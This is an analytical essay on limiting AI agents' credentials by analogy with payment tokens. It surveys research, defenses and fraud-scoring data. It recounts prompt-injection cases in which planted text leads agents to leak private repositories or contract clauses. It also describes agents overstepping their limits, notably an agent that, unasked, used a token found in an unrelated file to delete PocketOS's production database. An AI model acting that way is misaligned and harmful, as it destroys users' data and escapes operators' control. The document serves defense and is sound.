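Xu built test tasks from the tables and found no single smallest grant for 30% to 33% of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace services, compared with 3.2% for Google. An operator can therefore usually find the smallest sufficient grant, although real agents may meet a different mix of tasks. The operator still wouldn't know how much harm an agent could do with that grant.

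Microsoft assigns nearly every permission a privilege level from 1 to 4. In one of Xu's examples, two level 4 permissions would both let an agent list and create permission grants, but one reaches 355 parts of the interface and the other only 11. The equal rating may be reasonable, because someone who can create permission grants can acquire more authority, but it leaves out how much of the interface each permission reaches.

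### How permitted actions combine

Two card tokens with a $200 limit each can be used to spend at most $400 in total, but two API permissions that are fairly harmless separately can become dangerous when one agent has both.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding agent that holds a classic GitHub token with the `repo` scope. The agent needs two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one repository, but the token lets it use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. In an attack the paper cites, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found.

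The leak requires access to private data, a way to send it out, and exposure to a stranger's text. Parkinson and colleagues call this combination by its common name, the "lethal trifecta". Reading a private repository doesn't by itself send the contents to outsiders, and an agent that can only publish has nothing secret to reveal.

Parkinson and colleagues propose charging an agent for the authority it holds, at a price that rises as its session comes closer to having all three dangerous properties. The multiplier is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of those properties already present. One property gives a multiplier of 1.5 and two give 3. The third would make the price infinite, so the system refuses it. The price reflects how the danger grows when powers combine, but they say it does not estimate loss. An administrator chooses the weights, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for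 changing settings.

An agent's powers can also come from different credentials. Many agents use tools through Model Context Protocol servers, which are programs that let the agent take certain actions on a service. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to these systems, notes that an attacker who manipulates an agent gains the combined powers of all the tools it has loaded. So an operator who gives an agent a token that can only read private files also needs to know whether the agent can send email.

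### Why broad credentials persist

Parkinson and colleagues point out that a token limited to reading one repository would have prevented the attack. GitHub offers such tokens and calls them fine-grained. A developer can choose which repositories the token covers, make it read-only and set an expiry date, but broad tokens are still common.

Some services don't offer the limit that a task needs. GitHub's *Authorizing OAuth apps* says that OAuth apps cannot get read-only access to source code. Fine-grained tokens can be read-only, but developers cannot use one to contribute to a public project they don't belong to, to work across several organizations at once or to reach GitHub's package service. GitHub says it is working to close these gaps, but for now someone who needs one of these functions may have to use a classic token.

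Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond OAuth* that adding more scopes would not be enough. A scope can permit an agent to make transfers, but it can't ordinarily restrict the agent to transferring $100 to Bob. There are too many possible amounts and recipients to list in advance, and some values are unknown until the task is under way, as when a user asks an agent to transfer a quarter of a bank balance. A card number doesn't specify an amount either, but every card payment has the same few important fields, so one kind of limit covers them all. Agents also take actions that lack those fields, such as deleting something on GitHub, which a limit on amounts would not restrict.

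Agents' tasks are also hard to predict. After summarizing issues, the same coding agent may have to fix a failing program, which requires permission to write, and then work in another repository. An operator who grants only what today's task needs will soon have to grant more. AI models can't yet reliably choose permissions for the operator. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes an earlier test in which leading models set permissions before a task began, and sometimes withheld access that the task needed and granted access that it didn't.

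Setting permissions also takes work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) observes that companies have long given employees permissions by role, because nobody could reissue them for every task. It argues that software could reissue an agent's permissions for each task, since the tasks arrive as text that a program can read. Asking the user to approve each extra permission is less promising. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Many of those requests were probably legitimate, but people who approve almost every request are unlikely to catch the rare bad one.

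Unused authority also rarely causes trouble day to day, so nobody has a pressing reason to remove it, and it can grow without anyone deciding to expand it. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), GitHub's official server for agents had more than 90 tools, including ones that delete files, and most agent software gave users no easy way to select a safe subset. Most of that software also accepts new tools automatically when a server adds them, so an agent could gain the power to delete repositories through an update its user never saw.

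### Measurements of excess authority

Automated software had more authority than it needed before AI agents existed. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows that found 99.8% had excess privileges.

Researchers have since examined thousands of Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, but few have measured excess authority directly. *Agent Authenticator* cites an analysis of 5,205 servers, of which 88% required credentials. About 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. A static key can be narrow, but it typically keeps the same authority from one task to the next. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025) found that 1,438 of 2,562 servers used network functions and 1,237 used system functions such as running commands. Many of these servers must have needed those functions, so the counts are a better measure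 of what an attacker could exploit than of excess authority.

*My Credentials, Please* (2026) comes closer to measuring excess permissions. Its screening of 4,806 servers flagged 787 that could access files even though file access was not their listed purpose. In some cases the access was justified, such as when a server saved its own data. Tests on running servers confirmed 150 vulnerable cases, some of which could expose credentials stored on the user's machine.

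A server may also fail to check who is using its authority. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) tested whether 6,137 servers properly checked authorization on each call and judged 46.4% vulnerable.

Developers rarely write down what an agent may do. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) found explicit permissions in 31 of 6,145 agent configuration files, about 0.5%, compared with 33% of files for GitHub's automated workflows. Some agents may have limits set elsewhere, so the share of unrestricted agents is probably lower than these figures suggest.

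Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* describes a survey by Teleport, which sells access control software. In the survey, 70% of respondents said their AI systems had more access than a person in the same role would get. Organizations with over-privileged AI had an incident rate of 76%, compared with 17% for those that restricted access to what each task needed. The survey doesn't show that broad access caused the difference, since companies that restrict access probably take other precautions too.

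The harm from excess authority also depends on whether agents use it. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could do the job. Six models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of tasks, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in fewer than 10%.

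The researchers also made the ordinary tools fail with temporary faults such as connection errors, and many models then switched to the powerful ones. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool at the start in 5 tasks, in 13 after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 after trying two.

Newer results are more encouraging. When Xu asked six frontier models to choose between grants that were all sufficient, they picked one with no smaller alternative in 99.0% of 1,708 decisions. But those models chose from a list and did not face failing tools. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) repeated the 544 tasks with eight models and found that labelling each tool with its privilege cut unnecessary use of powerful tools by up to half. On most models, the labels mainly delayed the switch to powerful tools until the ordinary ones had failed.

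### The deletion of PocketOS's database

An agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, also turned to a more powerful credential when a task went wrong. On April 24, 2026, it deleted the company's production database, which customers were using. The next day, the founder, Jer Crane, published an account titled *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The hosting company, Railway, replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Mahmoud Abdelwahab. The two accounts agree on the main events.

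PocketOS was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent was working in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it found that some credentials did not match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage on Railway. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and no attacker had planted an instruction.

The agent searched for a Railway token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses for its services. The agent used it to send Railway's API a `volumeDelete` command with the volume's identifier. Railway checked the token and deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation. Crane says the call took nine seconds.

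The volume held production data, and the backups PocketOS could see disappeared with it. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane's team reconstructed reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's later account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but the error is plausible and would explain why Crane's written rules against destructive actions did not help. An agent that misjudges what it is deleting may not recognize the action as dangerous.

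Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was "effectively root", with full control. Abdelwahab answers that narrower tokens existed and that this token was the broadest type, with access to everything in the account. He admits that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

Railway's *Public API* supports part of each version of events. A developer can create a token for an entire account, one workspace or one environment in a project, so Crane was wrong that tokens could not be limited by environment. But the documentation lists no way to limit these tokens to particular operations, such as managing web addresses. A token limited to the staging environment could not have deleted a volume that belonged only to production. A token for the production environment, where a company's public web addresses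 normally are, would probably still have allowed the deletion.

Other customers had noticed this gap. In *API token read only access*, a thread on Railway's help forum, mariocodesforfun asked whether read-only access was available. A later commenter wanted a read-only token to use with AI agents.

A placeholder might have prevented the deletion, depending on how PocketOS had set up its credential proxy. If the company had moved every Railway token into the proxy and had not allowed this agent to use the one for web addresses, the agent would have found only a placeholder in the file, and Railway would have rejected its request. A proxy helps because someone has to decide which agent may use which credential, and a token forgotten in a file no longer works for whoever finds it.

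But suppose the agent had permission to use that token because managing web addresses was part of its job. It would have sent the placeholder to Railway's real API, and the proxy would have put in the real token. Checking the destination would not have helped, because Railway's API receives every command at the same URL, whether the command adds a web address or deletes a volume. To block the deletion, the proxy would have had to read the command inside the request and apply a rule that this agent may never delete a volume. Kenney and colleagues likewise judged that their vault did little to contain connectors with too much authority.

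PocketOS would also have had to know that the token was dangerous. Crane says the company had no idea the token could delete volumes and would never have stored it otherwise. A $200 limit on a payment token protects even a customer who has never thought about the worst case.

Coding agents also go beyond their tasks in tests without an attacker. In an example from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), three of four popular coding agents deleted an old settings file called `.env.old` during a harmless task. Deleting it required only ordinary access to the developer's files.

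### Broad cards and narrow keys

The contrast with cards has limits, because cards permit more than the $200 example suggests. A shop that has saved a customer's card can charge it while the customer is asleep. A single approval can start a subscription that lasts for years. A forgotten $20 monthly subscription costs $1,200 over five years, though no single payment looks alarming. A thief can also use a card to buy gift cards and spend them almost like cash. The damage may go beyond the sum taken, for instance if an empty account causes someone to miss a rent payment.

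Even so, these examples all involve the same kind of request. Gift cards make stolen money easier to spend but don't increase the amount taken from the cardholder. A subscription takes more over time, which a limit on the total can address. In each case the direct loss is money from one account, so the bank can limit the amount and enforce that limit without knowing what the thief plans to buy.

Some API credentials are also narrow. A classic GitHub token with no scopes can read only public information. Misusing a key that can only read published economic statistics could do little harm beyond using up the owner's request quota. A key that can only be used to buy answers from an AI model is much like a card, because the main loss is the bill, which a spending limit caps. For credentials like these, premise 2 is true and the comparison with a card token is fair.

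A narrow credential can still permit serious harm. A fine-grained GitHub token that can only read one repository permits one kind of action, but if the repository contains trade secrets or passwords, a single read could ruin a company. The operator has to know what the repository contains as well as what the token permits.

Premise 2 is therefore false for the general-purpose tokens that coding agents often hold, but true for some single-purpose keys. An operator can check each credential by writing down the worst outcome it permits, both alone and combined with the agent's other powers. If the worst outcome is a bill with a fixed limit, the card comparison holds. If it is the loss of a production database, any agent allowed to use the token can still cause that loss, even if the token is hidden.

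## Tying a credential to one destination, amount or use

PocketOS would have kept its database if the token in that forgotten file had worked only for managing web addresses. Premise 3 is that operators can make a placeholder, or the credential behind it, useless outside a set destination, amount or time. More of the payment system carries over to agents under this premise than under any other, because engineers have built an agent version of nearly every limit on a payment token.

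### Limits on payment tokens

According to *Tokenisation* (2016), a note from the Berlin Group, a European payment standards body, EMVCo's 2014 framework allows a token to be restricted to particular devices, merchants, transaction types, date ranges or channels. EMVCo calls these limits domain restriction controls and says that only its own payment tokens have them. A string issued by a vault company usually doesn't cross the card networks, so the networks can't enforce limits on it.

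A token payment can also include a cryptogram, a "transaction-specific cryptographic code" (Fahmi, *EMV Payment Tokenisation Specification Technical Framework*). A thief who records the token and cryptogram from one purchase can't reuse them for another, because the next purchase needs a new code.

Stripe, a payment processor, has added limits on amounts for purchases through agents. Its *Process payment credentials from an agent* describes a shared payment token, which the business running the agent creates and passes to a seller. The token refers to a card or other payment method that Stripe has stored, and never reveals the card number. According to *Create a SharedPaymentIssuedToken*, the business names the seller, the currency and the maximum amount, and can add an expiry time. The sample request sets a limit of $10 and an expiry time of 24 hours. *The Shared Payment Issued Token object*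 shows that Stripe also records how much the seller has taken so far. The business can revoke the token at any time.

These limits cap the loss whoever causes it, but whether the token names the right seller depends on what fills in its fields. A deceived agent can't redirect the money if ordinary software copies the seller and price from an order the buyer has confirmed. But if the language model fills in the fields after reading a fraudulent shop's website, the token will be valid for that shop.

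*Defining Purpose-Limited Secrets* (2026) gives a precise account of what it means to narrow such a token. A purpose has three parts: a set of merchants *M*, a maximum amount *C* and a time window *T*. Whoever holds the token can replace (*M*, *C*, *T*) with (*M*′, *C*′, *T*′) only if

*M*′ falls within *M*, *C*′ ≤ *C*, and *T*′ lies inside *T*.

Suppose a finance department holds a token that can be spent at any branch of an office supplier, up to $500, in December. It can give an agent a version limited to one branch, up to $50, on December 10, and the agent can narrow that further but can't widen it. The merchant checks the chain of changes at the time of payment without contacting the bank. A merchant alone can't tell whether the agent has already spent the token elsewhere, so the bank enforces the limit of one use afterwards, from its log of deposits.

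### The same limits for API credentials

The credential proxy's destination check is the closest equivalent to limiting a payment token to one merchant. It works well against theft but restricts a deceived agent much less. A token for one grocery shop determines who gets the money, but a rule that a credential may go only to GitHub determines only which company processes the request. GitHub processes requests for millions of projects, including an attacker's, so the check is closer to a token that works anywhere on the Visa network. An agent that copies a private repository into a public one would pass the check, because every request goes to an approved host.

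For limits by device and for one-time cryptograms, the counterpart is DPoP. Fett, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, define it in an internet standard also known as RFC 9449. It prevents the use of copied OAuth tokens in four steps:

1. The application creates a pair of matching keys and keeps the private one.
2. When it requests an OAuth token, it signs a short proof with the private key. The login server then ties the token to the public key.
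3. For every later request, the application signs a new proof that contains the method, the web address, the time and a unique number.
4. The service checks that the proof matches the token's key and can refuse a proof that it has already received.

*DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026), published by WorkOS, which sells login software, says DPoP makes token theft a "non-event". That is roughly right if the private key stays secret. DPoP would have made the tokens stolen from Salesloft useless unless the thieves had also obtained the keys. But if an agent is tricked into making harmful requests, its own software will sign proofs for them. The proof also doesn't cover the body of a request, which often determines what the request does.

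*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, is another OAuth standard and offers a counterpart to limits on amounts. It adds a parameter called `authorization_details`, in which an application describes the exact permission it wants. A late draft from the IETF (2022), which publishes these standards, gives the examples of transferring 45 euros to Merchant A and of having read access to one directory and write access to one file. The login server can show these details to the user and attach them to the token, and the service then enforces them. This overcomes the weakness in scopes that Sharma and colleagues described, but only if the service has defined a request type with fields for an amount and a recipient.

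OAuth applications normally have to ask the login server for a narrower token, but the holder of a macaroon can narrow it without asking a server. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) presents the design as a better version of the web cookie, which the paper describes as easy to steal and too broad in its authority. A chain of HMAC codes protects the restrictions in a macaroon, which are called caveats. HMAC is a function that combines a key and a message into a short code that nobody can work out without the key.

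The service starts with a secret key *K* and an identifier, and computes

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, identifier).

An operator who wants to add the caveat "only the repository shop-site" uses *s*₀ as the key for the next code:

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, "only the repository shop-site").

A second caveat, "before 3 p.m.", gives *s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, "before 3 p.m."). The operator gives the agent the identifier, both caveats and *s*₂, but not *s*₀ or *s*₁. The agent can't remove the time limit, because it would need *s*₁, which it can't calculate from *s*₂. It can still add a third caveat before passing the macaroon to another agent. The service has *K*, so it can recompute the chain, compare the result with the code it received and check each caveat against the request.

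An operator has to add the caveats before the agent gets the macaroon, since a deceived agent has no reason to restrict itself. A macaroon works for anyone who copies it, unless a caveat ties it to a holder.

Dantuluri and Sundi combined these ideas in about 160 lines of code. When one of their agents delegates work to another, a broker issues a new token that has narrower permissions, expires quickly and works only for the agent receiving it. The broker resisted 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. As expected from the design, a stolen token did work for an attacker who could also impersonate the agent it belonged to. In 2,000 random simulations, a compromised sub-agent could carry out 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 under an ordinary shared credential. Each action pairs a tool with a resource, so sending an e-mail from one account would count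 as a single action, whatever the e-mail contained.

### SUDP, in which a user approves one operation

Even with the limits above, a person or a policy must still decide which actions to allow. In *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026), the user makes that decision for each operation. The agent can propose an operation but never gains reusable authority, meaning anything that would let it cause further actions without approval.

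Suppose a developer wants an agent to delete an old branch (a separate line of work) from a code repository. A program called the custodian holds the developer's GitHub token.

1. Before any of this, the developer registers a passkey, a login key that stays inside a phone or laptop. The custodian encrypts its stored secrets so that opening them requires a key derived from the passkey.
2. The agent makes its usual request to GitHub, with a reference in place of the token. Software outside the agent turns the request into a fixed description *o*. This contains the credential, the method, the fields that affect what the request can do, a fingerprint of the body, an expiry time and the number of permitted uses.
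3. The custodian creates a random number *r*, good for one approval, and sends it to the developer's phone with the description.
4. The phone displays the operation. If the developer approves, the passkey signs the code β = H(label ‖ *r* ‖ H(*o*)), where H is a function that produces a short fingerprint of its input and ‖ joins two pieces of data. The same tap produces the key that opens the stored secrets.
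5. The custodian crosses off *r*, recomputes β from the description and checks the signature. If anyone has changed the branch name since the approval, β comes out different and the check fails.
6. The custodian decrypts the token, sends the request to GitHub and returns only the result to the agent.

For frequent, low-risk work such as reading an inbox, a user can sign a standing grant that the agent can use any number of times until it expires. The grant covers only the approved kind of action.

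Yu and colleagues say the closest precedent for SUDP is transaction approval in banking, such as dynamic linking, a European rule that makes the code approving an online payment valid only for a particular amount and payee. SUDP therefore borrows from a different part of the payment system than credential proxies do. They compared SUDP with several existing proxies, including the pattern Anthropic recommends, and judged that these hide the secret to varying degrees but don't tie a user's approval to a specific operation.

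Yu and colleagues evaluate SUDP mainly through proofs. They define seven security properties and prove that it has six of them, under standard cryptographic assumptions. The seventh, protection of the secrets while they are in the custodian's memory, needs special hardware. The researchers also timed the protocol over 100 repetitions on one machine. A direct call took 0.45 milliseconds and a call through SUDP took 1.21 milliseconds. These times exclude the slowest part, the user's approval, because software stood in for the passkey and nobody had to read a screen. How much work the approvals would create for real users is still unknown.

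The proofs also depend on conditions that an engineer must meet separately for each service. The description must include every field that affects what the request can do, the phone must display it faithfully, and the agent must not be able to change anything after approval. Even then, as the researchers acknowledge, SUDP will carry out a dangerous operation if the user approves it. In the PocketOS deletion, a phone screen that showed `volumeDelete` and a string of letters and digits would have been accurate, but a developer could easily have made the same wrong guess as the agent about which volume it was. The screen would have needed to show that the volume held the production database. If users approve almost every request, such mistakes would probably be common.

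### CapSeal, in which a broker checks each request

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) relies on rules written in advance and involves a person only if the rules require it. A broker, a trusted program on the agent's machine, holds the credentials and sends the requests itself.

The agent first registers a session, and the broker uses the operating system to confirm which program is calling. The agent then asks for a capability, such as permission to send data to one address at `api.example.com` in a set format. A policy engine grants the request, refuses it or requires further approval. If the request is granted, the agent receives a handle that works only in that session, for a limited time and a limited number of calls. To use the handle, the agent sends it with the request data, a sequence number, a one-time number and the time, so that the broker can reject copies of earlier requests.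 The broker checks all of this, adds the credential, carries out the action and removes any credentials from the reply. It then adds an entry to a tamper-evident log.

A separate component, called a typed executor, handles each type of action. The one for web requests checks the method, host, path, size and headers, then compares the body with a template that defines which fields it may contain. The template check could have stopped the deletion at PocketOS, because the command was in the request body.

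The executor for SSH, a system for running commands on remote machines, is stricter. It permits only a preset host, user and form of command, and it limits the number of arguments. It also checks the remote machine's cryptographic identity, in case an attacker has put another machine at the same address.

Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent its credentials directly. They used scripted prompts to try to make each system reveal a key or use it outside its limits.

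| | Two systems with direct credentials | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Web API key revealed | 100% | 0% |
| SSH key revealed | 0% | 0% |
| Credential used outside its limits | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 100% | 100% |

CapSeal stopped the leak of web API keys. The test gives no evidence that it prevents misuse, which is the purpose of its typed executors, because no misuse occurred in the unprotected systems either. A test in which those systems often failed would have been much more informative. The broker is fast. Over 500 measured trials per system, it added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command.

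### DelegateGuard and the limits of destination rules

Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *DelegateGuard*, attacking their own system with requests that stay within an agent's permissions. The system governs agents that pass work to other agents. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarize a confidential contract, and that agent asks a second one to format the summary. An attacker has hidden an instruction in the contract to send certain clauses to an outside web address.

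Before the work starts, a trusted program turns the user's task into a grant. The grant specifies its holder, its purpose, the categories of data the holder may move, the operations and destinations it may use, and how many times it may delegate. When an agent delegates, it can only narrow its grant. A monitor outside the language model then checks every action that moves data. In the contract example, the formatting agent's only permitted destination is the reply to the user, so the monitor blocks the transfer to the outside address. If the user cancels the task, every grant that descends from it stops working.

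The researchers assumed that an attacker could put text in anything an agent reads, including documents, shared memory and messages from other agents, but could not forge grants, alter the monitor or bypass it.

The tests covered five office tasks: sorting e-mail, scheduling, summarizing a contract, reviewing code and updating customer records. The 26 attacks fell into six families. In two, the agent requested something plainly outside the grant, such as a forbidden destination. In the other four, it tried to stay within the grant. It might describe a harmful purpose as part of a permitted one, move secret data while declaring that the data had no sensitive category, pass data to a second agent through shared memory, or put a secret in a message to a permitted destination that outsiders could read.

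The researchers compared DelegateGuard with four baselines. The first had no protection, the second allowed any action whose destination was on a fixed list, the third tracked which categories of data could go to which destinations, and the fourth blocked any outgoing message that contained the secret text. The researchers also tried five actions after the user had cancelled the task, and five that sent the wrong category of data to a permitted destination.

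| Defense | Leaks in 26 attacks | Legitimate actions blocked, of 5 | Actions allowed after cancellation, of 5 | Wrong data allowed, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Fixed list of destinations | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Tracking data categories | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Search for secret text | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

DelegateGuard did no better on leaks than a plain list of destinations, but in the last two columns it blocked all ten actions that the list allowed. Searching for secret text prevented every leak but blocked four of the five legitimate actions, because the tasks required agents to send confidential text to someone entitled to read it.

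Tests with language models had a similar result. Of two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B proposed the attacker's action in 42 of 45 attacks and Llama-3.2-3B in 44 of 45, and the monitor blocked every proposed action. In longer conversations with Qwen2.5-7B, 38 of 45 attacks caused a leak without protection, compared with 9 of 45 under DelegateGuard. All the legitimate tasks succeeded. Stronger models might propose fewer harmful actions, but the monitor applies the same rules whichever model is running.

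All of the leaks that got past DelegateGuard in these tests came from code review, where the agent's job was to post a comment on a public repository that anyone could read. The researchers prove in their Proposition 1 that this weakness affects every monitor that considers who is acting, for what purpose, with which category of data, through which operation and to which destination, but not what the message contains or how much. If such a monitor allows a harmless comment on a public page, it must also allow a comment containing a secret when everything else is the same, because it has the same information in both cases.

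The proof is short and clearly correct, and it applies to the destination check in every credential proxy. It also helps explain why limits work so well for payments. A card network that enforces a $50 limit checks the amount, which accounts for most of the harm a payment can do. Information has no comparable measure. A limit on the length of a comment would stop an agent from publishing a whole customer database, but not from publishing a password, which can fit in a dozen characters.

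DelegateGuard's protection also depends on what the original grant allows. When the researchers added one outside address to the grant for convenience, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, although the monitor worked as before.

### Three tasks with a limited credential

The practical question is how much of a task an operator can fix before the agent starts work.

A shared payment token can almost completely enforce an instruction to pay $50 once to one shop. The business sets the seller to that shop, the currency to dollars, the maximum to $50 and the expiry to one hour later. The shop could split the charge in two, but the total still can't exceed $50. A thief who copies the token can't spend it at another shop, and a deceived agent can't raise the limit. If the shop itself is dishonest, the buyer can lose at most $50.

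GitHub has no token that only allows an agent to delete one named branch. A fine-grained token that can change one repository's contents would also let the agent delete other branches and add code. But a proxy can enforce the limit, because GitHub's API gives each branch its own address. To delete the branch `old-login`, for example, the proxy would allow one deletion request to that branch's address within the next ten minutes, and nothing else. SUDP could show a developer the same details for approval.

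Approving a deletion by branch name still leaves a gap, because the name refers to whatever work is currently on the branch, and a colleague might add something important between the approval and the deletion. A careful operator would record the latest change at the time of approval and have the proxy refuse the deletion if a newer one appears. The worst outcome would then be losing work that someone had already agreed to delete.

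A customer e-mails a shop to ask when a chair will arrive, and the shop wants its agent to reply. The shop can limit the agent to one message, sent to that customer in the same conversation, without attachments and within ten minutes. These rules prevent spam and messages to the wrong person, but they don't restrict what the reply says. If the customer's e-mail contains a hidden instruction, the reply might include another customer's home address or promise a full refund. The promise would leak nothing but could cost the shop money. Proposition 1 applies because the recipient is permitted but is also an outsider.

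A template such as "Your order will arrive on [date]" replaces the free text with a field, and is good enough for many routine replies. It fails for customers with unusual problems, the ones the shop most wanted an agent to help. The shop can also let the agent read only the order in question, which leaves it little to leak, but the agent could still promise the refund. Or an employee can approve each reply. SUDP would hold the agent to the exact text the employee approved, because the description contains a fingerprint of the body. The employee would still have to read every message carefully, which uses up much of the time the agent saved.

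Code has the same problem as e-mail. An operator can restrict an agent to one file on one branch, but no field distinguishes a good change from one that lets an intruder in. Premise 3 therefore holds for actions whose harm depends on a few fields, but not for much of the writing and programming that people now give to agents.

### Why few services offer these limits

Someone has to write even the branch rule, and the card industry's advantage here has little to do with cryptography. EMVCo publishes a single set of specifications for free, with common interfaces from the merchant to the issuer, and keeps the registry of token service providers. A card network can make the format a condition of using the network, so a shop that wants to accept cards has to comply.

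That structure lets new limits spread quickly. Hwang (2026), in *Shopify adds Visa, Mastercard, AmEx token technology for AI agents*, reports that Shopify adopted the networks' tokens for agents in Shop Pay in October 2026. Hwang also notes that Stripe promotes a different method, so even payments have more than one format for agents. Both methods must still end in an ordinary payment with an amount and a payee.

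No organization has that kind of power over APIs. RFC 9396 standardizes where an application describes the permission it wants, but each service decides what the description may contain. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026) proposes a way for applications to look up the types of description a service accepts. Without one, developers need a separate agreement with each service. Zehavi works at a bank, and the main example in the 2022 draft of RFC 9396 is a bank transfer. The standard seems to fit payments best because banks already agree on what a payment contains.

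Macaroons have spread slowly. Birgisson and colleagues wrote in 2014 that earlier flexible credentials had failed because they were too complicated, too slow or impossible to introduce gradually, and they presented macaroons as a design that avoids all three problems. Madden gave a talk in 2024 that listed reasons not to use macaroons, beginning with "No standard". Newer proposals often add another format. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026), for example, combines web identity standards with its own capability token. Dantuluri and Sundi found no existing standard that met all eight requirements they set for agents.

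A shared protocol can still impose a limit on everyone who uses it. The Model Context Protocol, for example, ties each token to one server. This restricts only the token's destination, and only for services that adopt the protocol, but it doesn't depend on each developer being careful.

Companies between the developer and the service can also make narrow credentials the easy choice. Firerun's *Vercel Connect Now Mints a Separate Stripe Key for Each Agent* (2026) describes a feature from Vercel, a hosting company, that creates a separate Stripe key for each agent or task. An agent that reports daily revenue can get a key that only reads charges. Vercel said that most apps and agents use Stripe's default key, which has full access to the account, even though Stripe recommends restricted keys for agents. The feature relies on Stripe's existing support for restricted keys, so Vercel could not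 have done the same for a Railway token, which cannot be limited to particular operations.

Where a service offers no such limits, the operator has to enforce them in the proxy, with separate rules for each API. GitHub identifies a branch in the URL, while Railway puts the whole command in the request body, so a rule written for one won't work for the other. The proxy's rules also don't reduce the real credential's permissions, so anyone who gets a GitHub token out of the proxy can use it without those limits. A payment token stolen from a shop is still limited because the banks' side enforces its restrictions.

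## Fraud scoring and who can refuse a suspicious action

Limits set in advance don't stop a harmful request that stays within them. A £40 payment by a thief is well within a stolen card's £5,000 limit, so banks also judge each payment as it happens. Premise 4 is that an independent party similarly checks each use of an agent's credential and can refuse it.

### How a bank scores a payment

Suppose someone in Leeds who mostly buys groceries and train tickets appears to order a £900 phone at midnight from a shop abroad. As the request crosses the card network, a statistical model compares it with past payments and attaches a risk score. The issuer combines the score with what it knows about the customer, then approves the payment, declines it or asks the customer to verify it, for example with a passcode.

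Visa says its score uses more than 500 attributes and two years of the account's history. Mastercard lists information about the account, the purchase, the merchant and the device as inputs to its score. The calculation has to finish while the customer waits, and PaymentsJournal's *Using Artificial Intelligence, Visa Is Combatting Fraud* reports that Visa's takes about a millisecond.

The networks also see payments across many merchants, which no single shop can do. One small declined payment means little to a shop, but similar declines at hundreds of shops suggest that criminals are testing guessed card numbers. Visa (2026) reports that losses tied to this practice fell 16% in a year, and credits most of the fall to its own blocking.

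When a cardholder reports a payment as fraudulent, the issuer can label it as fraud, and the network can use that label to train the next version of its fraud-scoring model. Some labels are wrong, because people overlook small frauds on their statements or dispute purchases they really made, but the network keeps receiving new labels in large numbers.

### How much fraud gets through

The networks' performance figures are impressive, but they come from companies that sell these scores to banks. Visa says its score prevents $26 billion of fraud a year, which is partly a guess about what would have happened to payments that never went through. Mastercard said in 2024 that adding generative AI to its score raised detection by 20% on average in early modelling. According to PaymentsJournal's *Mastercard Taps Generative AI to Anticipate Fraudulent Activities*, the company's own analysis also found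 more than 85% fewer false positives.

Losses are easier to count. Nilson Report's *Global Card Fraud Losses at $33 Billion* (2026) gives the worldwide figure below, and The Paypers' *The ECB and EBA report reveals EUR 4.3 billion in fraud payments* gives the general European one. Hayashi's *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (2026) provides the rates for cards used in person, and AusPayNet's *FY25 Payment Fraud Snapshot* provides the Australian rates.

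| Payments | Period | Share of value lost to fraud |
|---|---|---|
| All cards, worldwide | 2024 | 0.064% |
| Cards issued in the European Economic Area | First half of 2023 | 0.031% |
| US debit cards used in person, on networks such as Visa and Mastercard | 2023 | 0.142% |
| Cards used in person, European Economic Area | 2023 | 0.007% |
| Australian cards used remotely, domestic shops | 2024–25 | 0.075% |
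| Australian cards used remotely, overseas shops | 2024–25 | 1.075% |

Visa and Mastercard operate in all these places, so access to their scores can't explain a twentyfold gap between American and European cards used in person. Much of the difference probably comes from the rules around the payment. The European Banking Authority found card fraud 17 times higher when the recipient was outside the area where the law requires strong customer authentication. Scoring works best when added to such rules.

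### Four conditions for scoring

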